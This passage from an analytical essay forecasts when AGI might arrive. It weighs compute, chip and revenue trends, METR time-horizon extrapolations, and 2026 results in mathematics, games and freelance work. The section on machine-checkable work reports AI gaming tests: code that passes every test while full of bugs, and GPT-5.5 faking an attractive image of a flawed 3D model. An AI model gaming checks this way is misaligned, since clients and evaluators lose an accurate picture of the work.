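That is 50 times the compute of the Claude models Kaplan described, so developers could keep enlarging their training runs for some time after the supply of chips slowed. Deliberate pauses have a similar effect, because factories keep making chips in the meantime. For example, Anthropic has postponed pretraining its next flagship model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026).

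A shortage of chips would still matter, because researchers find better algorithms by running experiments. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's total computing capacity grew from about 100,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2023 to 1.7 million two years later. Much of that capacity serves customers, but some is used for the research that makes small training runs so productive. Kaplan still regards compute as perhaps the most important resource for AI research. If he is right, slower growth in chips would first reduce the number of experiments, and models would improve more slowly only after a delay. The length of that delay would depend on how much of the research needs more compute, which nobody outside the companies knows.

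Kaplan's data also show where some of the recent gains came from. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text before reinforcement learning, so lower is better. Kaplan compared it with AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives his figures for four OpenAI models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
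| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The first three models were almost equally good at predicting text, and reinforcement learning accounts for much of the 22-point difference between their scores. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than any of them but scored well below o3.

Developers can't repeat that gain in the same way. In 2024 reinforcement learning used a tiny fraction of training compute, so they could increase it very quickly. Todd notes that it now uses more than half and can grow only about as fast as total training compute. Its effects are also hard to extrapolate because no publicly known law relates reinforcement learning compute to performance, as Patel remarked in February 2026 in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Todd replies that researchers have found a new source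 of progress every year or two, usually when an old one was running out.

Pretraining has started to improve again. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi reads OpenAI's published curve as almost flat for the nearly three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, followed by a huge improvement up to GPT-6.2. Bigger training runs, better methods or both could explain the later improvement, and the curve doesn't show which.

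### Chips, power and data

According to Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), the world's AI computing capacity has grown a thousandfold since the start of 2022, partly because the chip factories already existed. Before ChatGPT, manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could easily switch to AI chips.

That spare capacity is running out. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes all the leading AI chips, already devotes about half of its most advanced production to them, according to Todd. After one more doubling, output can grow only as fast as TSMC builds factories. Those factories print circuits with lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. Todd thinks that even at full capacity, ASML might supply only enough machines for chip production to grow by 20 per cent a year from 2029. If chips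 also improved by 30 per cent a year, total computing power would multiply by about 1.5 each year. A war over Taiwan could stop the supply of chips.

Growth in the computing power of newly sold chips has already slowed, from about sixfold in 2023 to about 2.5-fold a year since then. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

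Electricity is probably a softer limit. At current sales, AI chips would use at least 4 per cent of US electricity by 2028, so a further tenfold expansion by 2030 would take 40 per cent or more. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI, so companies could pay two or three times the usual price. They can't speed up construction as easily. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so companies need to start about now on any they want by the end of 2028.

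Data once looked like the nearest limit, because developers had used much of the good text on the internet. Reinforcement learning eases the shortage in subjects where a computer can check the answer. A model can attempt 100,000 mathematics problems, and developers can train the next model on the correct solutions. This works less well for a business strategy, which may take years to succeed or fail. AI can grade such work to some extent, since judging a plan is easier than inventing one. But if models can learn some jobs only from years of real experience, AGI could arrive later than predicted even if compute keeps growing.

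### Whether revenue can pay for it

Epoch AI estimated in May that companies' spending on AI chips and data centres will approach a rate of a trillion dollars a year in 2026. That is almost 1 per cent of world output, and it takes most of the operating profits of the cloud companies that do most of the building.

The leading laboratories have expanded faster than the industry by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20 per cent of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. If they had 20 per cent and quadrupled their capacity each year while the world's capacity tripled, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 per cent within five. After that they could grow only as fast as the world total.

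To keep quadrupling computing power every year after 2027, the industry would have to multiply its spending by about 2.7 each year, even if computing power per dollar kept rising by 49 per cent a year. Spending of a trillion dollars in 2027 would have to grow to about 19 trillion in 2030, nearly a fifth of the world's present output. Epoch AI concludes that this is feasible only if AI makes the economy grow dramatically faster. Progress would continue if spending grew more slowly, because even a constant budget would add new and better chips every year.

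Todd thinks revenue could grow enough. The leading AI companies earn about 100 billion dollars a year, and he calculates that if revenue keeps growing a little more than threefold a year, it will reach 10 trillion around 2030. Systems that generated that much revenue would probably be close to AGI, in the sense of being able to do most remote work. But this is weak evidence for the date. Revenue can reach 10 trillion dollars only if AI becomes able to do much more work, so extending the trend that far assumes most of what the forecast is meant to show.

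Short-term growth rates are also unstable. Revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In the spring of 2026, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* put the annual rate for the year so far at eightfold. By the end of September it had fallen to 5.5-fold.

Anthropic accounts for much of the acceleration in revenue up to the spring. Its revenue was growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold, so total revenue grew faster as Anthropic's share of it rose. Todd could not say whether Anthropic would keep its pace once it had no more market share to take, or slow to OpenAI's rate. If the whole industry grew at even OpenAI's rate until 2030, its revenue would reach roughly 10 trillion dollars.

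Until revenue covers the industry's spending, investors have to pay for part of the expansion. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in its November share listing, the largest in history, according to UA.News. That would cover about one month of the industry's spending on chips and data centres. If revenue stopped growing in 2027, companies would probably have to cut their orders before TSMC or ASML ran out of capacity, and compute growth would slow earlier than Todd expects.

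## Extrapolating the length of tasks AI can do

Compute and revenue measure how much companies put into AI, but not what the models can do. METR measures capability by the length of the tasks a model can complete. The longest tasks have gone from seconds to hours, and because this trend is easy to extrapolate to months and years, it appears in many arguments about AGI.

The LEAP panel forecast the 80 per cent time horizon, but METR's main figure is the 50 per cent horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length again means the time a skilled person takes, and the AI itself usually works several times faster. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are still one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at the same time. But debugging a complex system can be a long task, because each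 repair exposes a problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method in five steps.

1. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people between one second and 30 hours. In one of the shortest, the AI picks out a certain type of file from four names (three seconds). In a longer one, it works out from examples how to convert data from one format to another, and writes a program to do it (56 minutes). A computer scores every task.
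2. Skilled professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks. They made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours in all. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, an average in which a few very slow attempts count for less. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length.
3. An AI agent attempted each task about eight times, and each attempt counted as a success or a failure.
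4. The researchers fitted a curve that gives the agent's chance of success at any task length.
5. They read off the lengths at which the curve passes 50 and 80 per cent.

The curve has a simple formula:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵝ)

Here t is the length of the task, h is the 50 per cent horizon, and β sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half. For an 80 per cent chance, (t/h)ᵝ must equal a quarter, and if β is 0.86, that makes t a fifth of h. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of two hours would then have an 80 per cent horizon of 24 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the 80 per cent horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50 per cent one, and that both doubled at almost the same rate.

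Length is only one of the things that make a task hard for AI, so a model with a two-hour horizon doesn't have an even chance at every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about that length, and on tasks that take people 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From seconds to hours

The 50 per cent horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from April 2025. Over the whole period, it doubled every 207 days, or about seven months. Kwa and colleagues projected that, if this trend continued, the horizon would reach one month of human work, which they took to be 167 hours, in about mid-2029. The few models from 2024 and early 2025 had improved faster, and extending their trend instead gave a date of about 2027.

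The researchers were more confident in the growth rate than in any single model's time horizon. If the test tasks are easier for AI than most work of the same length, every model's measured horizon is too long, but the doubling time stays about the same.

In January 2026, METR enlarged the test to 228 tasks and measured 14 of the models again. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives these doubling times:

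| Models included | Original test | Version 1.1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Both versions showed a faster trend since 2023, but the new tasks made it look faster still. They lowered the estimated horizon of one GPT-4 model by 57 per cent and raised GPT-5's by 55 per cent, although neither model had changed. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so part of the apparent acceleration depends on which tasks it added.

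Later results favour the faster trend. On version 1.1, o3 has a horizon of about two hours. In May 2026, METR put the preview of Anthropic's Mythos at about 16 hours. That is three doublings in roughly a year, or one every four months. Early in 2026, a METR researcher wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the old trend implied a record of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Mythos nearly reached that with more than seven months left in the year.

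### Why the test is running out of tasks

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails, and few of those are left. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the enlarged test as nearly saturated, and since May METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on just five of those, so the other 26 lengths are estimates.

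Because the models fail so few tasks, small decisions in the analysis affect the estimates more. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the curve-fitting cut the 50 per cent horizons of recent models by up to 20 per cent. Even before that correction, the 95 per cent interval for Claude Opus 4.5 ran from just under three hours to just over twelve.

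Longer tasks are expensive to make. If METR wanted ten month-long tasks, with three successful human attempts at each, those attempts alone would take 5,010 hours, about twice as long as all the human testing in the original study. People also fail often. In that study, only 286 of the 558 attempts at the longer sets of tasks succeeded.

In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus responded to the excitement over Mythos by arguing that the test still has plenty of room at 80 per cent success, and more at 95. He is right about 80 per cent, where Mythos's time horizon was only about three hours. But METR can't measure a 95 or 99 per cent horizon well, because that would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could spoil the result.

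In August, METR's page still listed GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 among the models without a horizon. For the newest models, forecasters therefore estimate horizons from other benchmarks, often through the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the original of Anthropic's AECI. Among the models that METR has measured, about five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80 per cent horizon. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained 14 points a year since late 2024, while OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Those rates imply these doubling times:

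12 months × 5 / 14 = 4.3 months

12 months × 5 / 16.4 = 3.7 months

Todd used Anthropic's version of the index to estimate that the best available models can now complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. This looks like a 50 per cent horizon, since dividing it by five gives six to eight hours, close to other index-based estimates of the 80 per cent horizon. If so, models may have roughly reached the eight-hour mark that LEAP's median expert expected by 2030. But the estimate assumes that a five-point rise in the index still doubles task length, which nobody has been able to check for tasks this long.

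### From hours to months and years

This extrapolation assumes that in late November 2026 the 50 per cent horizon is 35 hours, the middle of Todd's range, and the 80 per cent horizon is seven hours. A month of work is 167 hours and a year is about 2,000. Going from 35 hours to 167, a 4.8-fold increase, takes about 2.25 doublings, or nine months at four months per doubling.

| Milestone | Doublings needed | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
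| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One month of work, 50% success | 2.3 | August 2027 | March 2028 |
| One month of work, 80% success | 4.6 | June 2028 | July 2029 |
| One year of work, 50% success | 5.8 | November 2028 | April 2030 |
| One year of work, 80% success | 8.2 | August 2029 | August 2031 |

If the extrapolation starts instead from the 16 hours measured in May 2026, the 50 per cent dates change by no more than about two months. Increasing the doubling time from four months to seven makes more difference, delaying the easiest milestone by seven months and the hardest by two years.

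Some people expect the slower rate to return. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, attributes much of the recent speed to companies rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, and predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, when that training can no longer grow faster than total compute. The rise from 16 hours in May to an estimated 35 in November would be a doubling in a little under six months, but both numbers are too uncertain to show that a slowdown has begun.

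### What horizon would count as AGI

Kwa and colleagues chose one month partly because a new employee often needs about that long to learn the job and start being useful. An AI that could work through a month-long task might pick up the same knowledge. They also drew on a proposal by the researcher Richard Ngo, who defines a "one-month AGI" as an AI that outperforms most knowledgeable people given a month for the task. Such a system would be better than people at founding companies and making scientific discoveries.

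A one-month horizon on METR's test is much less than the ability to do every office job, because the test covers software and related technical work. METR found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different horizon lengths, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. If the horizon in some necessary field is 100 times shorter than in software, it would need another 6.6 doublings to catch up, and would reach one month in November 2029 on the fast trend or early 2032 on the slow one. A forecaster who requires AGI to do every office job has to include this delay, but its size is mostly guesswork.

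The required task length also depends on the definition of AGI. Most people's daily work consists of tasks much shorter than a year, so a one-month horizon might be enough for Legg's minimal AGI if the AI were reliable and the horizon held in every field. Hassabis's Einstein Test requires a discovery that took about four years. Extending the horizon from one year to four takes two more doublings, which would add 8 to 14 months to the extrapolation.

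There may be no task length that marks the arrival of AGI because, as Kwa and colleagues point out, an AGI could technically have an infinite time horizon. People finish long projects by dividing them up and fixing mistakes along the way. An AI that did this as well as people would not fall further behind them as projects got longer. A time horizon that doubles at a steady rate never becomes infinite, so the doublings would have to come faster before such an AI could arrive.

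If progress accelerated so that the next doubling took four months and each one after that took 10 per cent less time than the last, AI would reach the one-year horizon in June 2028 instead of November. Infinitely many doublings would fit into the 40 months ending in March 2030. Even without taking an infinite horizon literally, a small, steady acceleration would bring very long tasks within reach before 2030.

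One way to look for the bend is to compare AI's success rates with people's, since people also fail more often on longer tasks. The result is unstable, because the calculation has no sensible answer once an AI's success falls with task length no faster than people's does. The title of one discussion, *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)*, gives an example equal to more than 800,000 years. A commenter there asked what it would mean for a hired person to have a 50 per cent chance of succeeding at a year-long task.

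For models up to March 2025, steady doubling fitted METR's measurements much better than a curve that reaches infinity at some date. The later acceleration could be the start of such a curve, but the data so far would look the same if growth had changed once from a slower steady rate to a faster one.

### Success on real work at OpenAI and Google

All these dates assume that METR's tasks resemble real work. The best evidence against that assumption comes from two of the companies building the models. OpenAI published *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* in September 2026 and *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* in November. Both report how often coding agents succeed at tasks that the company's researchers give them, grouped by how long each task would take a person. For the September report, an AI classifier judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out sessions where the outcome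 was uncertain.

The September figures require cautious interpretation because more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one human intervention. The November post counts tasks that agents completed on their own. The last column below shows what METR's formula predicts for a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 35 hours, when β is 0.86.

| Human time needed | Success in March | Success in October | Prediction from a 35-hour horizon |
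| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% | 90% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% | 83% |

Using the companies' data, the technology writer Ramez Naam estimates in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that agents succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Horizons estimated from ECI are 33 and 41 times longer, at about nine and six hours respectively. The original AI 2027 scenario, a well-known forecast of very fast progress, is more than 100 times too high by the same measure.

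The Google figure is Naam's reading of a chart released with Gemini 4 Argon in October. It covers only one period, so it can't show a trend, but Google's own conclusions are consistent with it. The model's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and says that people remain involved even where some components are becoming automated.

Naam had already adjusted the OpenAI figure upward because researchers sometimes give agents ambiguous or impossible tasks, and agents' tools sometimes break. If such problems made a tenth of tasks impossible to complete, an agent that succeeded at 80 per cent of the rest would score only 72 per cent overall. METR's 80 per cent figure should then be compared with the task length at which the raw score is 72 per cent, which is longer than the length at which it is 80 per cent. METR makes a similar correction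 before testing by removing tasks with confusing instructions or faulty scoring.

### How much of the gap remains

The longest 80 per cent horizon METR has measured is about three hours, for Mythos. That is 12 times Naam's figure for OpenAI and 21 times his figure for Google. The rest of the gap comes from extrapolating to newer models, and that extrapolation may be wrong.

Much of the remaining gap could come from differences between the people whose times are used. METR's professionals see a task for the first time, whereas a company's researchers know their own code. When Kwa and colleagues tested this on problems from METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the staff who maintained it, and the AI performed about as the contractors' times would predict. A task that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes could therefore take a newcomer one and a half to five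 hours. This explains the gap only if OpenAI's classifier estimated times for the company's own experts rather than for an ordinary programmer.

Staff may also delegate harder work as agents improve. OpenAI found that its researchers delegated more high-level and longer tasks over the year. Two tasks that would each take three hours can also differ greatly in difficulty. In October, agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run and serve models. A shift towards the second kind would hide progress. But researchers may also learn what agents are good at and give them more of that work, which would exaggerate progress. OpenAI warns that changes in what its staff delegate may account for part of the improvement.

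Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and automatic scoring. METR found that success drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead. This supports Naam on the length of the horizon, but it needn't affect how fast the horizon grows, because Kwa and colleagues found that agents improved at similar rates on the messier and cleaner tasks in their test.

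If the benchmark overstates the length of tasks AI can do by a constant factor, each milestone arrives later than forecast by a fixed amount of time. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, which take 20 months at four months per doubling or 35 months at seven. Naam makes the stronger claim that OpenAI's real 80 per cent horizon grew much more slowly than the benchmark trend from June to October, and that the gap is therefore widening.

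OpenAI's four percentages give a rough check. Fitting METR's curve to them, and treating the two groups as tasks of 2.8 and 5.7 hours, gives the following horizons:

| | March | October | Implied doubling time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The second row is much less certain than the first because it extends the curve to tasks far shorter than two hours. But it is consistent with Naam's claim that the 80 per cent horizon has grown slowly, while the 50 per cent horizon has grown almost as fast as METR's. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* noticed a similar but smaller difference in METR's own results for early 2026.

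A likely reason is that some failures have little to do with task length. If 15 per cent of tasks fail because of a broken tool or a misunderstood request, an agent has to succeed at 94 per cent of the others to reach 80 per cent overall. It may manage that only on very short tasks, however much better it gets at long ones. The 80 per cent horizon would then stay low until someone fixed those causes, and could rise sharply afterwards.

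If the trend in each row continues, the 50 per cent horizon will reach a month of work in mid-2029 and a year in late 2030, but the 80 per cent horizon won't reach a month until about 2041.

The earlier dates matter most for work that someone can easily check and try again, such as much programming. But repeated attempts help only with tasks that the agent sometimes gets right, and GPT-5 failed every attempt at a third of the tasks near its horizon. Where mistakes are expensive or hard to notice, even 80 per cent reliability is too low. A lawyer who got one contract in five wrong would lose the job, and most definitions of AGI include legal work.

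## What present systems can and cannot do

A time horizon reduces many abilities to one number, and that number depends heavily on whose tasks the testers use. Forecasters can also compare what the best systems of late 2026 have done with what each definition of AGI requires. The abilities of these systems are very uneven. AI has proved theorems that leading mathematicians did not expect to be proved for decades, but it still falls short of an ordinary employee at some office tasks.

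### The proofs of autumn 2026

The Riemann hypothesis states that, apart from some well-understood exceptions, every point where the zeta function equals zero lies on a single line. The function's behaviour is closely tied to how the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge worked on the hypothesis with Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis*. He chose which approaches to explore and Claude developed the arguments. By the final stages, Claude was far ahead of him.

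On 20 November Alpöge released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean. Nobody could read it all, but within a day specialists had run it through several independently written checkers. They also confirmed that the statement it proved was the Riemann hypothesis and that it relied on no unproven assumptions. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that superforecasters had given only a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

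It is not yet clear how original the proof is. The mathematician Terence Tao said in March that people prize this problem partly because a solution would probably need a new type of mathematics, or a link between areas that nobody had connected. Alpöge doesn't yet understand all the arguments. Jonathan Keating of Oxford said that OpenAI's October proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, used many ideas that people had already toyed with, but at first glance the full proof looked completely different to him, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*.

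The Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed, is about systems of equations of this form:

xᵢ − xⱼ = bᵢⱼ (mod p)

Here "mod p" means that only the remainder after division by a fixed number p matters. The conjecture states that even when some choice of values satisfies 99 per cent of the equations, finding one that satisfies at least 1 per cent is NP-hard. A fast method for finding one would therefore also solve a large class of famously difficult problems. If true, the conjecture settles how close to the best answer a fast method can get for many optimisation problems.

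In *More podcasts, conversations, talks*, Aaronson (2026) outlines Dana Moshkovitz's lecture on the proof. Moshkovitz is a complexity theorist who has worked on the conjecture since about 2009. Earlier attempts could not get past the limits of two known codes, which are ways of writing information with enough redundancy to expose errors. OpenAI's model found a new code that avoids those limits.

This proof was one of hundreds of results that OpenAI released on 6 October. Zvi reports in *New Math from OpenAI* that a single model attempted about 4,000 open problems, mostly with one prompt each, and produced 372 families of results, or roughly one for every eleven problems. The average solution took three hours' worth of computing.

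The October results are better evidence of generality than the Riemann proof, although the Riemann hypothesis is more famous. The problems came from number theory, graph theory, quantum physics and the theory of computation, and nobody guided the model through most of them. A system that can do all this is narrow only in that its work is all mathematical.

But people had chosen every problem and stated it exactly. Hassabis wants AGI to come up with important conjectures as well as prove them, and Zvi points out that nobody can yet show that AI is better than people at this. There are small signs of the ability. Anthropic describes an earlier attempt on the Riemann hypothesis in which Claude failed to prove it but found a related new result that nobody had asked for. Claude then offered to write the result up as a paper and recommended that a human number theorist check it.

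### Learning a game without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to testing generality directly. ARC Prize, which designed the test, defines AGI in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* as the ability to learn any skill that people can learn, with no more practice than people need. The test consists of games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and plan how to reach it. About 500 members of the public played the games before the launch, and the human standard for each level is the median number of actions taken by those who finished it.

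No leading model reached 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 at its launch in spring 2026, according to Particle.news' *ARC-AGI-3 Launch Exposes Sharp Gap Between Humans and Top AI Models*. The later scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Spring | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.37% |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| 2 September | GPT-6 | 99.95% |
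| 17 November | GPT-6.2 | 100% |

GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of the test's levels in the set-up that preserves its reasoning between moves. The designers had expected AI to still need more trial and error than people even after it could finish the games. Astra scored far lower in the standard set-up, where it had only the notes it chose to keep, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the test in that set-up too. The difference fits Hassabis's complaint about memory, since the model can work out an unfamiliar game but is less good at deciding what it will need to remember.

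These results also bear on Yann LeCun's main technical argument, that language models lack a model of the world. Before moving a full cup, a person can predict what will happen if it tips and choose a safer movement. LeCun thinks that systems trained to predict text learn how people describe the world without learning how it behaves, and so can't plan reliably in situations that nobody has described.

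Astra's play is good evidence against the strongest version of this claim. It turned each unfamiliar game into a compact set of logical rules, written in its own shorthand, and used them to plan sequences of moves. When the testers let it run code in a maze game, it wrote separate programs to find a path, handle combat and predict where the moving guards would go, and another to compare its predictions with what happened. A system that does this has a working model of the game, whatever is going on inside the network.

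However, each game has fixed rules, a definite goal and no element of chance. LeCun's argument is mainly about places like kitchens, which have none of these advantages. The best sign of progress in such places is a robotics test in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, on which Fable 5.1 scored 27.6 per cent and Fable 5.2 scored 64.9 per cent. But Anthropic ran the test itself, in a simulator, where objects may behave more predictably than real ones.

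If LeCun is right about the physical world, he has a strong case against an early date for HLMI, which includes manual work, but a much weaker one against an early date for Legg's minimal AGI, which includes only cognitive tasks.

### Paid work

The Remote Labor Index measures how often an AI agent can complete a freelance job to a professional standard. It consists of 240 real projects worth $144,000 in total, from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. The projects include work in architecture, product design, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI打工大排行* (2026).

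The evaluators judge each project in three steps:

1. The agent receives the client's brief and files. In the tests of summer 2026 it had 24 hours and could operate ordinary graphical software.
2. A human evaluator opens the finished work in the appropriate professional program and compares it with a version by a paid professional.
3. The project counts as automated only if the evaluator, judging as a reasonable client would, rates the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

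The score is the percentage of projects that pass. There is no credit for a nearly finished building plan.

| When | Best agent | Projects automated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

A percentage can't keep multiplying as it nears 100, so it is better to extend this trend using the odds, the number of successes for each failure. The odds rose from 0.026 to 0.70, about 27-fold, in little more than a year. If they kept rising at that rate, agents would complete 90 per cent of the projects by about the end of August 2027.

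That date rests on very little data. With only 240 projects, chance could move the latest score by about six points either way. The test conditions also changed in July, when the testers added a second agent that inspected the work like a demanding client and sent it back for correction, and let Fable 5 spend up to 150 dollars on a project, three times the limit for the other models. The current record also belongs to only one model. Anthropic lists Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra lower, at about 21 per cent.

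Time horizons don't predict these scores well. In programming, tasks that take people longer are usually harder for AI, but 凤凰网科技 reports that this pattern does not hold across the projects in the index. An agent may complete a long job that is mostly calculation but fail a short one because it can't see that a ring looks clumsy.

Freelance projects also have a written brief and a clear end, which much office work lacks. Epoch AI has tested models on its own employees' tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded them as it would grade staff. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65 per cent on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch AI's capabilities index, but neither met the standard for an employee (Hong, 2026, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real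 work?*).

Hong and colleagues give three reasons why results on other benchmarks look better than this. Benchmark designers often compare new models with old ones instead of with people, they choose tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models for the test.

Companies' demonstrations show what the best models can do when everything goes well. According to Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic had Fable 5.2 coordinate more than 1,000 agents for eight days to build a prototype operating system, and the model designed three working electronic devices. But Anthropic chose which projects to publicise, so these examples can't show how often such work succeeds.

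### How near each definition is

The table compares these results with the main definitions of AGI.

| Definition | Best evidence so far | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal AGI (Legg) | Models learn new games in fewer moves than a typical person | Dependable performance on ordinary tasks, with no glaring weakness |
| AGI (OpenAI) | An agent completes 41% of freelance projects | Most economically valuable work, without supervision |
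| Powerful AI (Amodei) | Proofs of famous conjectures, and engineering projects that last a week | Equally strong results in most other fields |
| AGI (Hassabis) | The same proofs | New theories and art forms, and physical skill |
| AGI (LEAP) | Models score 65% on a research organisation's own tasks | Beating nine in ten professionals in every office job |
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Large gains in simulated robotics | Most physical work, at a lower cost than people |

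OpenAI's definition and minimal AGI look closest to being met. With one more improvement as large as the last, a model could complete a majority of freelance projects, although these are only a small part of economically valuable work. Definitions that contain "every" or "all" are much further from being met because they depend on the tasks AI does worst, so an advance in mathematics such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not bring them closer.

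### Where a machine can check the answer

Many researchers attribute the unevenness to differences in how easily a computer can check the work. Amnon Shashua, the founder of Mobileye, who now spends most of his time on an AI start-up, makes this argument in Globes' *Approaching super-intelligence*. He says an AI with a perfect checker can try enormous numbers of unusual ideas and keep the one that works, but it stays conservative without one.

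Suppose a model's attempts at a problem are right only 1 per cent of the time. If a perfect checker examines 300 independent attempts, the chance that it finds at least one correct answer is:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

Suppose the checker also accepts one wrong answer in a hundred. Of every 10,000 attempts, it would accept 100 right answers and 99 wrong ones. About half of the accepted answers would be wrong, and nobody could tell which without another check. Lean solves this problem in mathematics, but in most jobs the only check is the opinion of someone who knows the work.

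Software can be checked only in part. No algorithm can decide in general whether two pieces of code do the same thing, so developers rely on tests, which cover only some cases. Shashua says that AI looks for shortcuts wherever the goal and the test differ, which can produce code that passes every test but is full of bugs. GPT-5.5 took such a shortcut in a design project on the Remote Labor Index, where it used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a 3D model that was still flawed.

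If this explanation is right, we can infer little from AI's success at mathematics about when it will be able to do the jobs of managers, teachers or architects. The best evidence against the explanation is the Remote Labor Index, on which the share of acceptable projects rose about sixteenfold in a year. People judged those projects, and no computer program can certify that an animation is good enough to sell. Part of the reason for the rise may be that an imperfect checker is still useful. The agent that played the demanding client could open the files, compare them with the brief and find mistakes, even though it couldn't prove that the work was good.

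Present models limit how far this can go. When the index's researchers tried replacing their human evaluators with AI, the AI judge gave GPT-5.5 a score nearly three times too high, The Decoder reports. Judging a building design requires using the design software and noticing what looks wrong, and the agents did the work badly because they were weak at these same skills. An AI judge with the same weaknesses will approve the agents' mistakes. As models get better at using software, they should get better at both doing the work and judging it.

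Between the two latest Fable models, gains were not consistently larger on work that is easy to check. The score on one difficult coding test rose from 32.4 to 49.1 per cent. The score on the Remote Labor Index rose by more, from 17.9 to 41.3, but on another test of knowledge work it rose only from 61.5 to 66.1. Models began improving much earlier in checkable subjects, but it isn't clear that they are still improving faster there. Shashua won't predict when other sciences will catch up with mathematics, and he thinks it could take years or happen in two months.

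### One ability or many skills

The economist Robin Hanson has a deeper reason to doubt that success at mathematics will carry over to other fields. On his blog, Overcoming Bias, he describes a disagreement about intelligence that he has followed since 1984. One side holds that intelligence consists of a few powerful ways of learning, and that a system that masters them can quickly learn nearly anything. The other side holds that intelligence is a huge collection of particular skills, most of which AI developers will have to work on separately.

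Hanson takes the second view. People who are good at mathematics tend to be good at learning other hard things, which seems to support the first view. He attributes this to better brain hardware, which runs the same inherited collection of human skills faster and more reliably. An AI trained mainly on mathematics and code would lack that collection, so he expects that even an explosive improvement in those two subjects would take decades to spread through the economy.

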